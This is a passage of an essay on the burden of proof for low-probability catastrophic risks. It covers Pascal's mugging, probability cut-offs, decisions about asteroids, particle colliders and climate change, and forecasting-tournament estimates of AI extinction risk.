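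Thorstad has had almost the opposite experience with philosophy journals. He says that editors and referees most often reject his criticisms of effective altruism because they consider the views he criticises too weak to be worth answering. One editor complained of "silly napkin-math" in the arguments Thorstad was attacking. Mathers doubted that most philosophers were so dismissive, and noted that leading journals publish a lot of work on longtermism. Still, the burden seems to depend partly on the audience, since critics have to work harder among people who already worry about existential risk, while some philosophers expect the worry itself to be defended first.

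In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel said that AI researchers who doubted the arguments about catastrophe rarely wrote detailed replies. People outside the subject were afraid of looking ignorant. An advocate who hears few objections may therefore have a good argument, or may just have opponents who chose to spend their time on other things. A funder who wants to find out can pay someone to write the strongest objection.

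### Demands that are fair to both sides

A demand for evidence is useful only if a true claim is more likely to meet it than a false one. Asking for a past example of human extinction fails this test, because nobody could provide one, however great the danger. Asking a sceptic to rule out every possible catastrophe also fails, because someone can always think of another. Asking for expert consensus is better, but a new danger may not have any experts yet.

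Thorstad is right to ask for reasons before he accepts a figure of 1 percent, but a figure of 1 in 100,000 needs reasons too. Neither side has to justify an exact number, but each should be able to explain roughly why its figure isn't 100 times higher or lower. A very detailed claim should start with a low probability, whether it is a story about how everyone dies or a prediction that "AI will be developed gradually, people will notice each problem and fix it in time."

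The committee could put this to Maya and Tom before it orders the review. Maya would name the assumptions about transmission that make her high-risk model much more alarming than the other one. Tom would name the comparison behind his low starting estimate and explain why engineered diseases belong in it. Each would then write down which findings from the review would change their estimate, and by how much. If Maya can't think of any result that would lower hers, the committee shouldn't pay for a review on the basis of her estimate. It also shouldn't wait for Tom to be persuaded if he can't think of any result that would raise his, since he isn't waiting for evidence.

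## Whether high stakes lower the standard of proof

Maya could object that it is unfair to ask the same of her and Tom, since her mistake would only waste some money and his could kill everyone. Defenders of low-probability risks give this difference as their main reason for refusing to prove their case first.

### Two mistakes with different costs

Suppose the committee could spend $10 million either on a precaution against an engineered pathogen or on health programmes that would save 2,000 lives. The precaution would save 200,000 more lives than the health programmes if the danger is real, but would do nothing if it isn't.

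| | The danger is real | The danger isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the precaution | right decision | mistake, costing 2,000 lives |
| Refuse | mistake, costing 200,000 lives | right decision |

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Refusing costs p × 200,000 lives in expectation and paying costs (1 − p) × 2,000, so paying is better when:

p > 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 200,000) ≈ 1 percent

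This is the earlier break-even calculation in another form. It also shows how much evidence the committee needs. Say that it starts with a credence of 1 in 10,000 and that refusing wrongly could cost various numbers of lives:

| Lives lost by wrongly refusing | Probability needed to pay | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 percent | 10,000 times as likely if the danger is real |
| 200,000 | 1 percent | 100 times as likely if the danger is real |
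| 20 million | 0.01 percent | none |
| 2 billion | 0.0001 percent | to justify refusing: 100 times as likely if the danger isn't real |

In the last row, the burden has moved to Tom. He can't win by pointing out that Maya has no new evidence, because a credence of 1 in 10,000 was already more than enough at those stakes.

The first column is the number of lives the precaution would save, which may be far smaller than the number in danger. Taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary can also do serious harm, as a ten-year pause in AI development might.

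High stakes also don't make the danger any more likely. In the last row, the committee could be 99.999 percent sure there was no danger and still be right to pay.

### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, thinks people overlook this principle partly because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation". Price (2023) proposes his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as the slogan, meaning that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously.

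Price was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed the subject as fearmongering. He doesn't take a side on whether AI is dangerous. He points out that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the concern, and argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to reject it with the certainty such stakes require.

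His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The cold had caused seals called O-rings to fail in the booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned his managers in a memo that people could die. The day before the launch, with the forecast below freezing, he and four colleagues concluded that launching was too dangerous and argued against it for hours. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April".

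NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote an appendix to the official report, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests that commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights might give a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

This is less demanding than it sounds. At $5,000 a life, and counting only people alive today, eliminating a 1 in 10 million risk of extinction would be worth $4 million. That would pay for a small research team for a few years, but it wouldn't justify shutting down an industry.

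Price also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set aside concern about existential risk, and says that anyone who finds this unfair hasn't understood a basic principle of risk management. He uses two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Hospital emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because it would be much worse to send home someone who was. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one.

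That seems right for decisions like the one about *Challenger*, where waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm. But the asymmetry depends on the decision, so it can't settle who has the burden of proof for every proposal. It favours Maya when she asks for a cheap review, but may not when she asks for a ban. *Challenger* is also an easy case because we know how it ended. Engineers must sometimes have delayed launches that would have gone well, and those delays don't become famous.

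Price considers the objection that the *Challenger* engineers had objective probabilities to work with, while nobody has them for AI. He answers that this is a difference of degree. No one had run large trials on shuttles either, and experts often have to turn qualitative judgements into rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is fair, but the difference is large, since Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they expected to fail and had data about it, while nobody has designed a superintelligent system.

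He also asks whether a low enough bar would forbid almost anything ("When do you want us to launch – never?"). He calls this a reasonable point, and thinks any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he doesn't think it matters for AI, where the probabilities people give are far from tiny. If he is right, taking AI risk seriously hardly requires a low bar, since a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe would pass quite a high one.

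### Tests that assume a chemical is harmless

Environmental lawyers have argued about the same asymmetry for decades. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* credits the economist Talbot Page as among the first to identify it. In 1978 Page pointed out that wrongly clearing a dangerous chemical can do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. Ordinary significance tests guard mainly against the second mistake, overregulation. Researchers start from the "null hypothesis" that the chemical is harmless, and usually reject it only if a harmless chemical would produce results at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time.

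Suppose 1 percent of people get a certain illness each year, and a pesticide might double that to 2 percent. Researchers follow 200 people exposed to the pesticide for a year. They expect two cases if it is harmless and four if it isn't. To reject harmlessness at the 5 percent significance level, they need at least six cases. If the pesticide does double the risk, they have only about a 21 percent chance of seeing that many, so the study would usually miss the harm.

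Some environmentalists would relax the 5 percent limit. If the researchers required only four cases, they would catch the harmful pesticide 57 percent of the time, but they would also condemn a harmless one 14 percent of the time, up from under 2 percent. That trade-off is good if missing a danger is much worse than condemning a harmless chemical. Adelman warns that the trade-off is often less favourable, and that the 5 percent limit isn't a standard of proof. A result that passes it doesn't mean the chemical is 95 percent likely to be harmful.

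He prefers the equivalence test, which presumes that the chemical is at least as harmful as some limit until the producer shows that it isn't. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires such tests from companies seeking to sell generic drugs. With the limit set at 2 percent, the maker of the pesticide would succeed only if none of the 200 people fell ill. Even if the pesticide were harmless, that would happen only about 13 percent of the time.

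If between one and five people fall ill, neither side can prove its case, and the decision depends entirely on who has the burden. This happens 85 percent of the time with the harmless pesticide and 77 percent of the time with the harmful one. A regulator can choose which mistake to make more often by moving the burden, but it needs a bigger study to make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Nobody can run this kind of study on human extinction, but a scientist who is used to assuming "no effect" until the data show otherwise may do the same with existential risk.

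### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody could foresee what AI would do. He argued that no one had predicted the effects of the printing press or fire either, and that it was still good that people went ahead with fire. He called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future we might imagine, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

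The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He tested three arguments that might get Cowen from "nobody knows" to "it will be fine" by applying them to an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth.

The first argument, that we should assume this won't wipe out humanity because things hardly ever do, depends on which past cases we compare it to. We have no past cases of alien starships arriving, and for AI we can choose between different sets of cases. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have not wiped out humanity, but on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species appeared and, by Alexander's account, wiped out its predecessor. People on LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

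The second argument is that disaster is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. By this reasoning, if you can think of 100 such stories, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1 percent, and if you think of 100 more, it is half that. This can't be right, because inventing stories doesn't make anyone safer.

According to the third, we should assume that the chance is zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors had no study showing that the new virus spread between people, and none showing that it didn't, but told the public to relax.

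Alexander adds that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50 percent. This has the same weakness as the second argument. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all be 50 percent likely, so the answer depends on which statement you consider first. His own estimate of the risk, 33 percent, came from thinking about it at length.

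Cowen could have made a better argument from the same starting point. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, then nobody can foresee the effects of slowing it down, so we shouldn't assume that caution is safe. That weakens the case for a pause, but it doesn't support pressing ahead with AI.

### Asking developers to prove safety

Some advocates reverse the demand and say that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. This is a rule about action, like the rule for generic drugs, and a regulator can apply it to a system it believes is probably harmless. But an advocate who concludes that a system is dangerous because nobody has shown it to be safe commits the safe uncertainty fallacy in reverse.

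There are good reasons for such a rule. The company usually knows most about its system and makes money from the release, while other people share the danger. Adelman describes a similar argument for the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against serious threats before the evidence is conclusive. Its supporters say that industry should bear the burden of uncertainty because otherwise the potential victims will.

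The drug rule works because the regulator sets a limit and companies can run a test. Proving that a catastrophe is unlikely enough is harder. To be 95 percent confident, from testing alone, that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 10 million per use, a regulator would need about 30 million independent uses of a system without a catastrophe. Even to confirm its own target of 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe launches in a row. Nobody should run a test that might end in extinction, either.

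A developer would therefore have to argue from an understanding of the system and from tests of smaller failures. A regulator can fairly ask for that, as long as it says in advance what evidence would be enough. If no evidence could be enough, the rule is a ban, and those who want a ban should defend it as one, including the losses it would cause.

The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international agreement, contains a weaker version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anyone advocating a measure must still show that there is a threat and that the measure is worth its cost.

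### Pascal's mugging

Under the error-cost argument, the probability needed to justify action keeps falling as the stakes rise, with no lower limit. This is a problem because someone who wants your money could describe a bigger disaster instead of providing evidence.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, retells the best-known example, which comes from Bostrom. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But if he allows a one in a trillion chance that the offer is genuine, it is worth this much:

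10<sup>18</sup> days × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 1 million happy days

If Pascal lowers the probability, the stranger can promise more. Pascal could set the probability at exactly zero, but then no evidence could change his mind, even if the stranger took him to the Seventh Dimension.

Kosonen also describes a version about extinction. A man in a pub says a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale is also developing vaccines, but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill. He has left his wallet at home, so he tells you that you can save humanity by buying him a pint of that ale.

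Maya has a better case than this man if she can explain why her pathogen is dangerous. If she relies only on the size of the disaster, or just asserts that the probability is "nontrivial", a move Thorstad criticised on Reflective Altruism, it is hard to say how her case differs from his.

One reason to resist the mugger is that the usual practical defence of maximising expected value, that it works out best in the long run, doesn't apply to him. A funder who makes 300 independent bets, each with a 1 percent chance of success, has about a 95 percent chance that at least one will succeed. If each bet had a one in a trillion chance, the funder would need to make about 3 trillion of them to have the same chance of at least one success.

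Another answer adapts the old reply to Pascal's wager that some other god might punish believers. The mugger might do the opposite of what he promises, and torture people because you paid him. The two possibilities cancel out only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. With a thousand quadrillion days at stake, a difference of one in a trillion between them is still worth a million days.

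This many-gods reply also has a problem, as *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* shows. Suppose a friend gives you a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10 million chance of winning $50 million, so its expected value is $5. But perhaps we live in a computer simulation, and the beings who run it hate gambling and will punish you horribly for keeping the ticket. If you use one far-fetched possibility to answer the mugger, you need a reason to ignore this one.

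For existential risk, the reply works only if a precaution is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. People have given reasons to worry about this for some AI safety research, but it is hard to think of any for giving hospital staff better masks.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third answer. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the probability that you are one of them should shrink as that number grows. This stops the mugger from winning by raising his offer. But Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that, for a large enough number, no evidence could then convince you that you were one of those people, because it would always be more likely that your brain had produced the evidence by accident.

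### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes the simpler rule of treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century, and Kosonen lists some of the cut-offs that people have suggested since. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's daily chance of death and a 37-year-old's, which he thought worried nobody.

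Monton's limit, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, is far lower. It is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row. He treats such a run as something that won't happen. He thinks the limit is partly up to each person, within reason.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, so it is sometimes reasonable to round that probability to zero.

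Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, reaches a similar result without a fixed cut-off. He uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. A long shot doesn't normally dominate a safe choice. But if you care about the total value in the world, you are also very unsure how much value there is that your choice doesn't affect. Adding that uncertainty to both options can make the one with the higher expected value dominate. It doesn't do so when the advantage depends on a sufficiently small probability of an extreme payoff, so you may then choose the safe option. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, Tarsney has suggested that for practical purposes this might happen at around 1 in a billion.

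Philosophers have raised many objections to fixed cut-offs. One is that a probability just above the line counts in full, wherever the line is. Under Monton's rule, a chance just above the line can still outweigh any certain benefit if the prize is big enough, which is the sort of choice he wanted to avoid.

You can also bring the probability of almost any event below the cut-off by describing the event in more detail. A 10 percent risk of extinction this century is, on average, a risk of about 1 in 365,000 on any particular day, which is below both Buffon's cut-off and Condorcet's. Kosonen thinks a sensible version of the rule can't allow us to ignore the 10 percent risk just because the risk on each day is so small. One version avoids the problem by ranking all outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the two extremes. She argues that extinction would still count under this version,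 because outcomes even worse than extinction are likely enough to fill the bottom extreme.

Small probabilities also add up across people. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. The bullet will probably hit somebody. But if each person can ignore their own small chance of being hit, each of them should approve, because they all enjoy the excitement.

Kosonen thinks the hardest problem for people who ignore small probabilities is that they can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Suppose you use Buffon's cut-off and hold a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1,000. If your number comes up, a stranger will offer to swap your ticket for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $10 million. You would accept, because 1 in 1,000 is above the cut-off and the new ticket is worth $10,000 in expectation. Today, though, your chance of winning the $10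 million is only 1 in 100,000, so you count it as nothing. You would therefore pay $5 now to stop the stranger from making the offer, even though you could keep your ticket for free by saying no.

None of this makes it wise to pay the mugger. In Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the devil offers someone with a year to live a 99.9 percent chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years for a slightly lower chance, and so on. Every trade looks worth taking, but after about 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>. To avoid this outcome, you have to turn down at least one trade that would make your life ten times longer for a tiny extra risk.

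*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), a Global Priorities Institute paper by Beckstead and the philosopher Teru Thomas, shows that this problem is general. Any theory must either accept gambles like the devil's, pass up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allow that one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. So the objections to cut-offs aren't decisive, because every alternative also has a serious drawback.

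### How far 1 percent is from a cut-off

A risk of 1 percent is 100 times Buffon's cut-off and about 1,400 times Condorcet's. It is 10 million times the figure attributed to Tarsney and 20 trillion times Monton's. Pascal's mugging doesn't justify ignoring every risk below 1 percent, because half a percent is far higher than the probabilities that make the mugger's offer absurd.

This assumes that the 1 percent is sound. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that probabilities can fall extremely fast in large systems. The chance that 20 coins all land on heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins less than one in a trillion. If a catastrophe required dozens of unlikely, independent failures, its probability could be that small. But a single cause can produce many failures at once, so a sceptic has to show that the catastrophe in question does require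 many independent ones.

Sceptics can also fall back on the point that any one donor is very unlikely to make a difference, even if the risk is high. An EA Forum *Summary* of one of Kosonen's papers calls this the "No Difference Argument". Her conservative estimate is that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. She gets this by assuming a risk of 0.1 percent and supposing that the money removes a hundredth of it. If smaller and larger sums have effects in proportion, these are the amounts that would reach each cut-off:

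| Cut-off | Probability | Spending needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about $700 million |
| Tarsney (suggested) | about 1 in a billion | $100,000 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents |

Buffon's cut-off implies that even a foundation with $1 billion should ignore its own effect on the risk, while Monton's implies that almost no donor can ignore theirs.

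Kosonen answers the No Difference Argument with an example in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with its own operator and a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. An operator who ignores chances below Buffon's cut-off won't launch. If every operator reasons this way, the asteroid hits, but if they all launch, they have a better than 99 percent chance of stopping it. Kosonen therefore finds it plausible that each operator should consider what the whole group can achieve.

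A commenter asked why someone who cares only about consequences should do this. You can decide only whether to launch your own interceptor. One possible answer is that you should follow the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. Another is that your choice is evidence of what similar people will choose. Both are controversial. It is also odd if your reason to launch disappears when you learn there are no other interceptors, since yours is just as likely to work.

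Kokotajlo (2018) points out that many ordinary actions have the same feature. It is hard to find a view on which you should ignore your effect on humanity's long-term future but should still vote, wear a seatbelt or build safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. A seatbelt takes a couple of seconds to put on, but a person who had to give up a year's income each time might reasonably go without.

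So a funder still has to consider the cost, and can often decide without any cut-off. On Kosonen's figures, spending $10 million on AI safety would save fewer of the people alive today, in expectation, than spending it on health programmes.

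## The threshold applied to asteroids, particle colliders, climate change and AI

A busy funder might still prefer the simple rule of dropping all risks below 1 percent. But people have already made decisions about asteroids, particle colliders, climate change and AI, and those decisions can be compared with what they would have done under the rule.

### Asteroids

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the chance of an impact this century by an asteroid wider than a kilometre as 1 in 120,000, or about 0.0008 percent. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Ord's view that an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs, would carry a high risk of human extinction, though some people might survive. Ord considers extinction less likely for asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, but doesn't rule it out.

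The estimate is this low partly because astronomers went looking. Ord puts the chance of such an impact in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. None of the 95 percent of these asteroids that astronomers have found is going to hit Earth in the next hundred years, so only the other 5 percent still matter:

1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

A funder applying the 1 percent threshold before the asteroid search would not have paid for it, because the starting probability was 1 in 6,000, or 0.017 percent.

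The US government has paid for work on asteroid risk. In 1998 NASA took on the goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and in 2005 Congress told it to look for those wider than 140 metres too. In 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which is some evidence that people could deflect a dangerous one.

Astronomers had to make the case for the asteroid search, and they had good evidence. They could point to craters, count asteroids through telescopes and, in 1994, watch the pieces of a broken comet hit Jupiter. Nobody seems to have asked them to show that the risk was 1 percent.

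The search looks like a bargain once disasters short of extinction count as well. It cost about $100 million. Suppose an impact of this size would kill a tenth of humanity on average, and that people could stop any asteroid they found in time. The search would then save:

800 million × 1/6,000 × 0.95 ≈ 127,000 lives

That is about $800 per life, compared with $5,000 for the health programmes. The $800 excludes the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which people would pay only if they found one on its way. Most of those deaths would happen in disasters that humanity survived, so a funder who looked only at the probability of extinction would ignore most of the benefit. Smaller asteroids may matter too. Seth Baum has proposed treating any asteroid wider than 100 metres as a possible global catastrophe, because it is very uncertain how well civilisation would cope.

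### Particle colliders

Some people have worried that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, for example by making a growing black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two papers from 1999 and 2000 with estimates of the risk from the RHIC, an American collider, ranging from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000. The astronomer Martin Rees says that the most favoured theories in physics imply zero risk, but that some alternative theories don't.

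The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva is much more powerful than the RHIC. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008. The reviewers argued that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with at least as much energy for billions of years without destroying it. They didn't give a probability of a catastrophe.

That argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates flies on through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, whereas two beams colliding head-on could create a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. So in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which cosmic rays also hit and which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If those collisions made black holes that could destroy the Earth soon enough to matter to us, astronomers wouldn't see so many old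 stars of this kind.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the United States from taking part in the Large Hadron Collider project until there had been more safety work. The judge dismissed the case that September because the American share of the project was too small for the environmental law they relied on to apply. In 2010 an appeals court also ruled against Wagner because he had shown only a speculative fear of harm, and he needed to show a credible threat to bring a case.

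Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in the same year. It held that the size of the feared damage, even the destruction of the Earth, didn't excuse the complainant from explaining how the experiments could cause it. This is close to the opposite of Price's slogan, "Big bang, low bar", although the court asked only for a conceivable mechanism, which is also a low bar.

The burden of proof in court therefore fell on those who wanted to stop the collider, and the judges never had to find that it was safe. Outside court, CERN had taken on some of the burden by publishing its reviews, but it also chose who would write them.

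In *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts* (2021), Johnson thinks judges could do better than this without learning much physics. He says no credible source considers a black hole disaster likely, but the chance that a safety assessment is wrong can't be calculated, and most of the people qualified to check it work in the same field. He would have judges examine whether the assessors had a conflict of interest, whether anyone had been careless or credulous, and how far their argument depended on untested theory. He fears that the law will fail when people need it most if courts never act on an uncertain risk, and that basic research may die if they never allow one.

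Johnson's test is a sensible way to decide how much to trust a report. But a conflict of interest at CERN would only be a reason to discount CERN's assurances. It wouldn't make black holes more likely, and physicists elsewhere can check the argument about old stars.

Under the 1 percent rule, a funder would have refused to pay for research into collider disasters. That was probably the right decision after the 2008 review, since it is hard to say what another study would look at. Refusing before the reviews would have been a mistake, because they took little more than some physicists' time, and without them nobody would have had a good reason to be confident that colliders were safe.

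The rule would be much worse for deciding which experiments to allow, because a laboratory that imposes a risk on everyone needs a far stricter limit than a funder deciding what to study. An experiment with a 0.9 percent chance of destroying the Earth would pass, even though that chance implies 72 million expected deaths. Even the highest RHIC estimate, 1 in 100,000, implies 80,000 expected deaths, and the lowest implies 160.

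### Climate change

Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the coming century. As ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, both Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, writing in 2022, concluded that the direct risk of extinction appears very low, and Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. Many people who rank existential risks put climate change below AI and engineered pandemics, partly because of these low estimates and partly because so many people already work on climate change.

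The burden of proof has been on those who say that climate change could end humanity. They have to explain how, which is difficult because heat, drought and crop failure could kill enormous numbers of people but would probably leave some places habitable. The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also made the worst outcomes look less likely, by narrowing the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to between 2.5 and 4 °C.

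"Likely" in the panel's usage means a probability of at least two thirds, so a "likely" finding can have up to a one in three chance of being wrong. In one model, a common type of cloud broke up once carbon dioxide reached about three times its present level, which would add another 8 °C of warming. The modelers stress how uncertain this is. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the worst cases are "dangerously unexplored". Their complaint has some force, because a lack of known routes to extinction is reassuring only if people have looked for them. There has been some searching, since MacAskill drew on a long study of the question.

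Kemp and colleagues also object that estimates of the direct risk leave out how climate change affects other dangers. It might start wars, or leave countries too poor and divided to deal with a pandemic. Ord puts the total existential risk at about 1 in 6. More than half of that comes from AI, which warming probably affects very little, and the other risks add up to about 6.7 percent. If climate change raised that 6.7 percent by 15 percent of its value, it would add a full percentage point, enough to reach the 1 percent threshold. But for someone who thinks the total is only 1 percent, climate change would have to account for all of it to reach the threshold.

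Nobody has measured the indirect effect, so the funder can't be sure whether climate change meets the threshold. A low direct estimate isn't enough to justify dropping it. Governments and companies already spend well over $1 trillion a year on climate, so $10 million would be a very small addition, and that is a better reason for a small foundation to work on something else.

The 1 percent threshold would give governments an absurd answer on climate change. The case for cutting emissions rests mostly on deaths and poverty far short of extinction, and it would be strong even if the chance of extinction were zero.

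### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence on how people estimate extinction risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk generally, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests to forecast short-term events such as elections.

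The participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and the organisers offered prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better.

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction in 2100, so for questions that far ahead the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the other participants' answers and earned more when those predictions were accurate.

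Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10 percent of people within five years | 2.13 percent | 12 percent |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |

A threshold for extinction should be compared with the second row. A committee using that threshold keeps AI if it trusts the experts but drops it if it trusts the superforecasters. If the threshold is instead for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the committee keeps AI whichever group it trusts.

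Since the committee doesn't know whom to trust, it could take a weighted average of the two figures. The average would be above 1 percent if the experts' figure got a weight of about 24 percent or more. The committee could therefore drop AI on these numbers only if it were more than three quarters sure that the superforecasters' estimate was the right one.

The superforecasters' other answers are awkward for the rule. Here they are next to Ord's, which cover all existential catastrophes and run to 2120:

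| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38 percent | 10 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.074 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01 percent | 3.3 percent |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Any cause | 1 percent | 16.7 percent |

(The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. They left climate change out because experts told them that it would act too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, and that extinction from it was extremely unlikely.)

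On the superforecasters' figures, a funder with a 1 percent rule would drop every danger in the table, even though the total is 1 percent. The superforecasters didn't want to do that. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the final survey. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was short of money at the time, a judgement about neglectedness that doesn't require a high probability.

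### How little the debate changed

The teams made serious arguments on both sides. Some participants said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI system could cause a catastrophe in many ways, such as with biological weapons or attacks on supply chains, and might have to succeed only once.

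Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, and despite offers of money for persuasive arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing each clue, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, particularly when they could not be proved wrong until far in the future. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried the other participants would be.

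The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the subject by the time it came. Another had wanted calls instead of written comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

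The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in 2023 that gave people much more time. The 22 participants, who disagreed about AI, each spent between 25 and 100 hours on it and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

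### Whom to trust

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their members' scores on reciprocal scoring. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI, and the best fifth of the AI experts gave 0.24 percent. A committee that trusted only these people and applied the 1 percent threshold would drop AI. But the best fifth of the experts was just five people. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

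The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so some may have volunteered because they were already worried.

Checking whose forecasts came true is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10 percent to what happened, and the experts about 25 percent.

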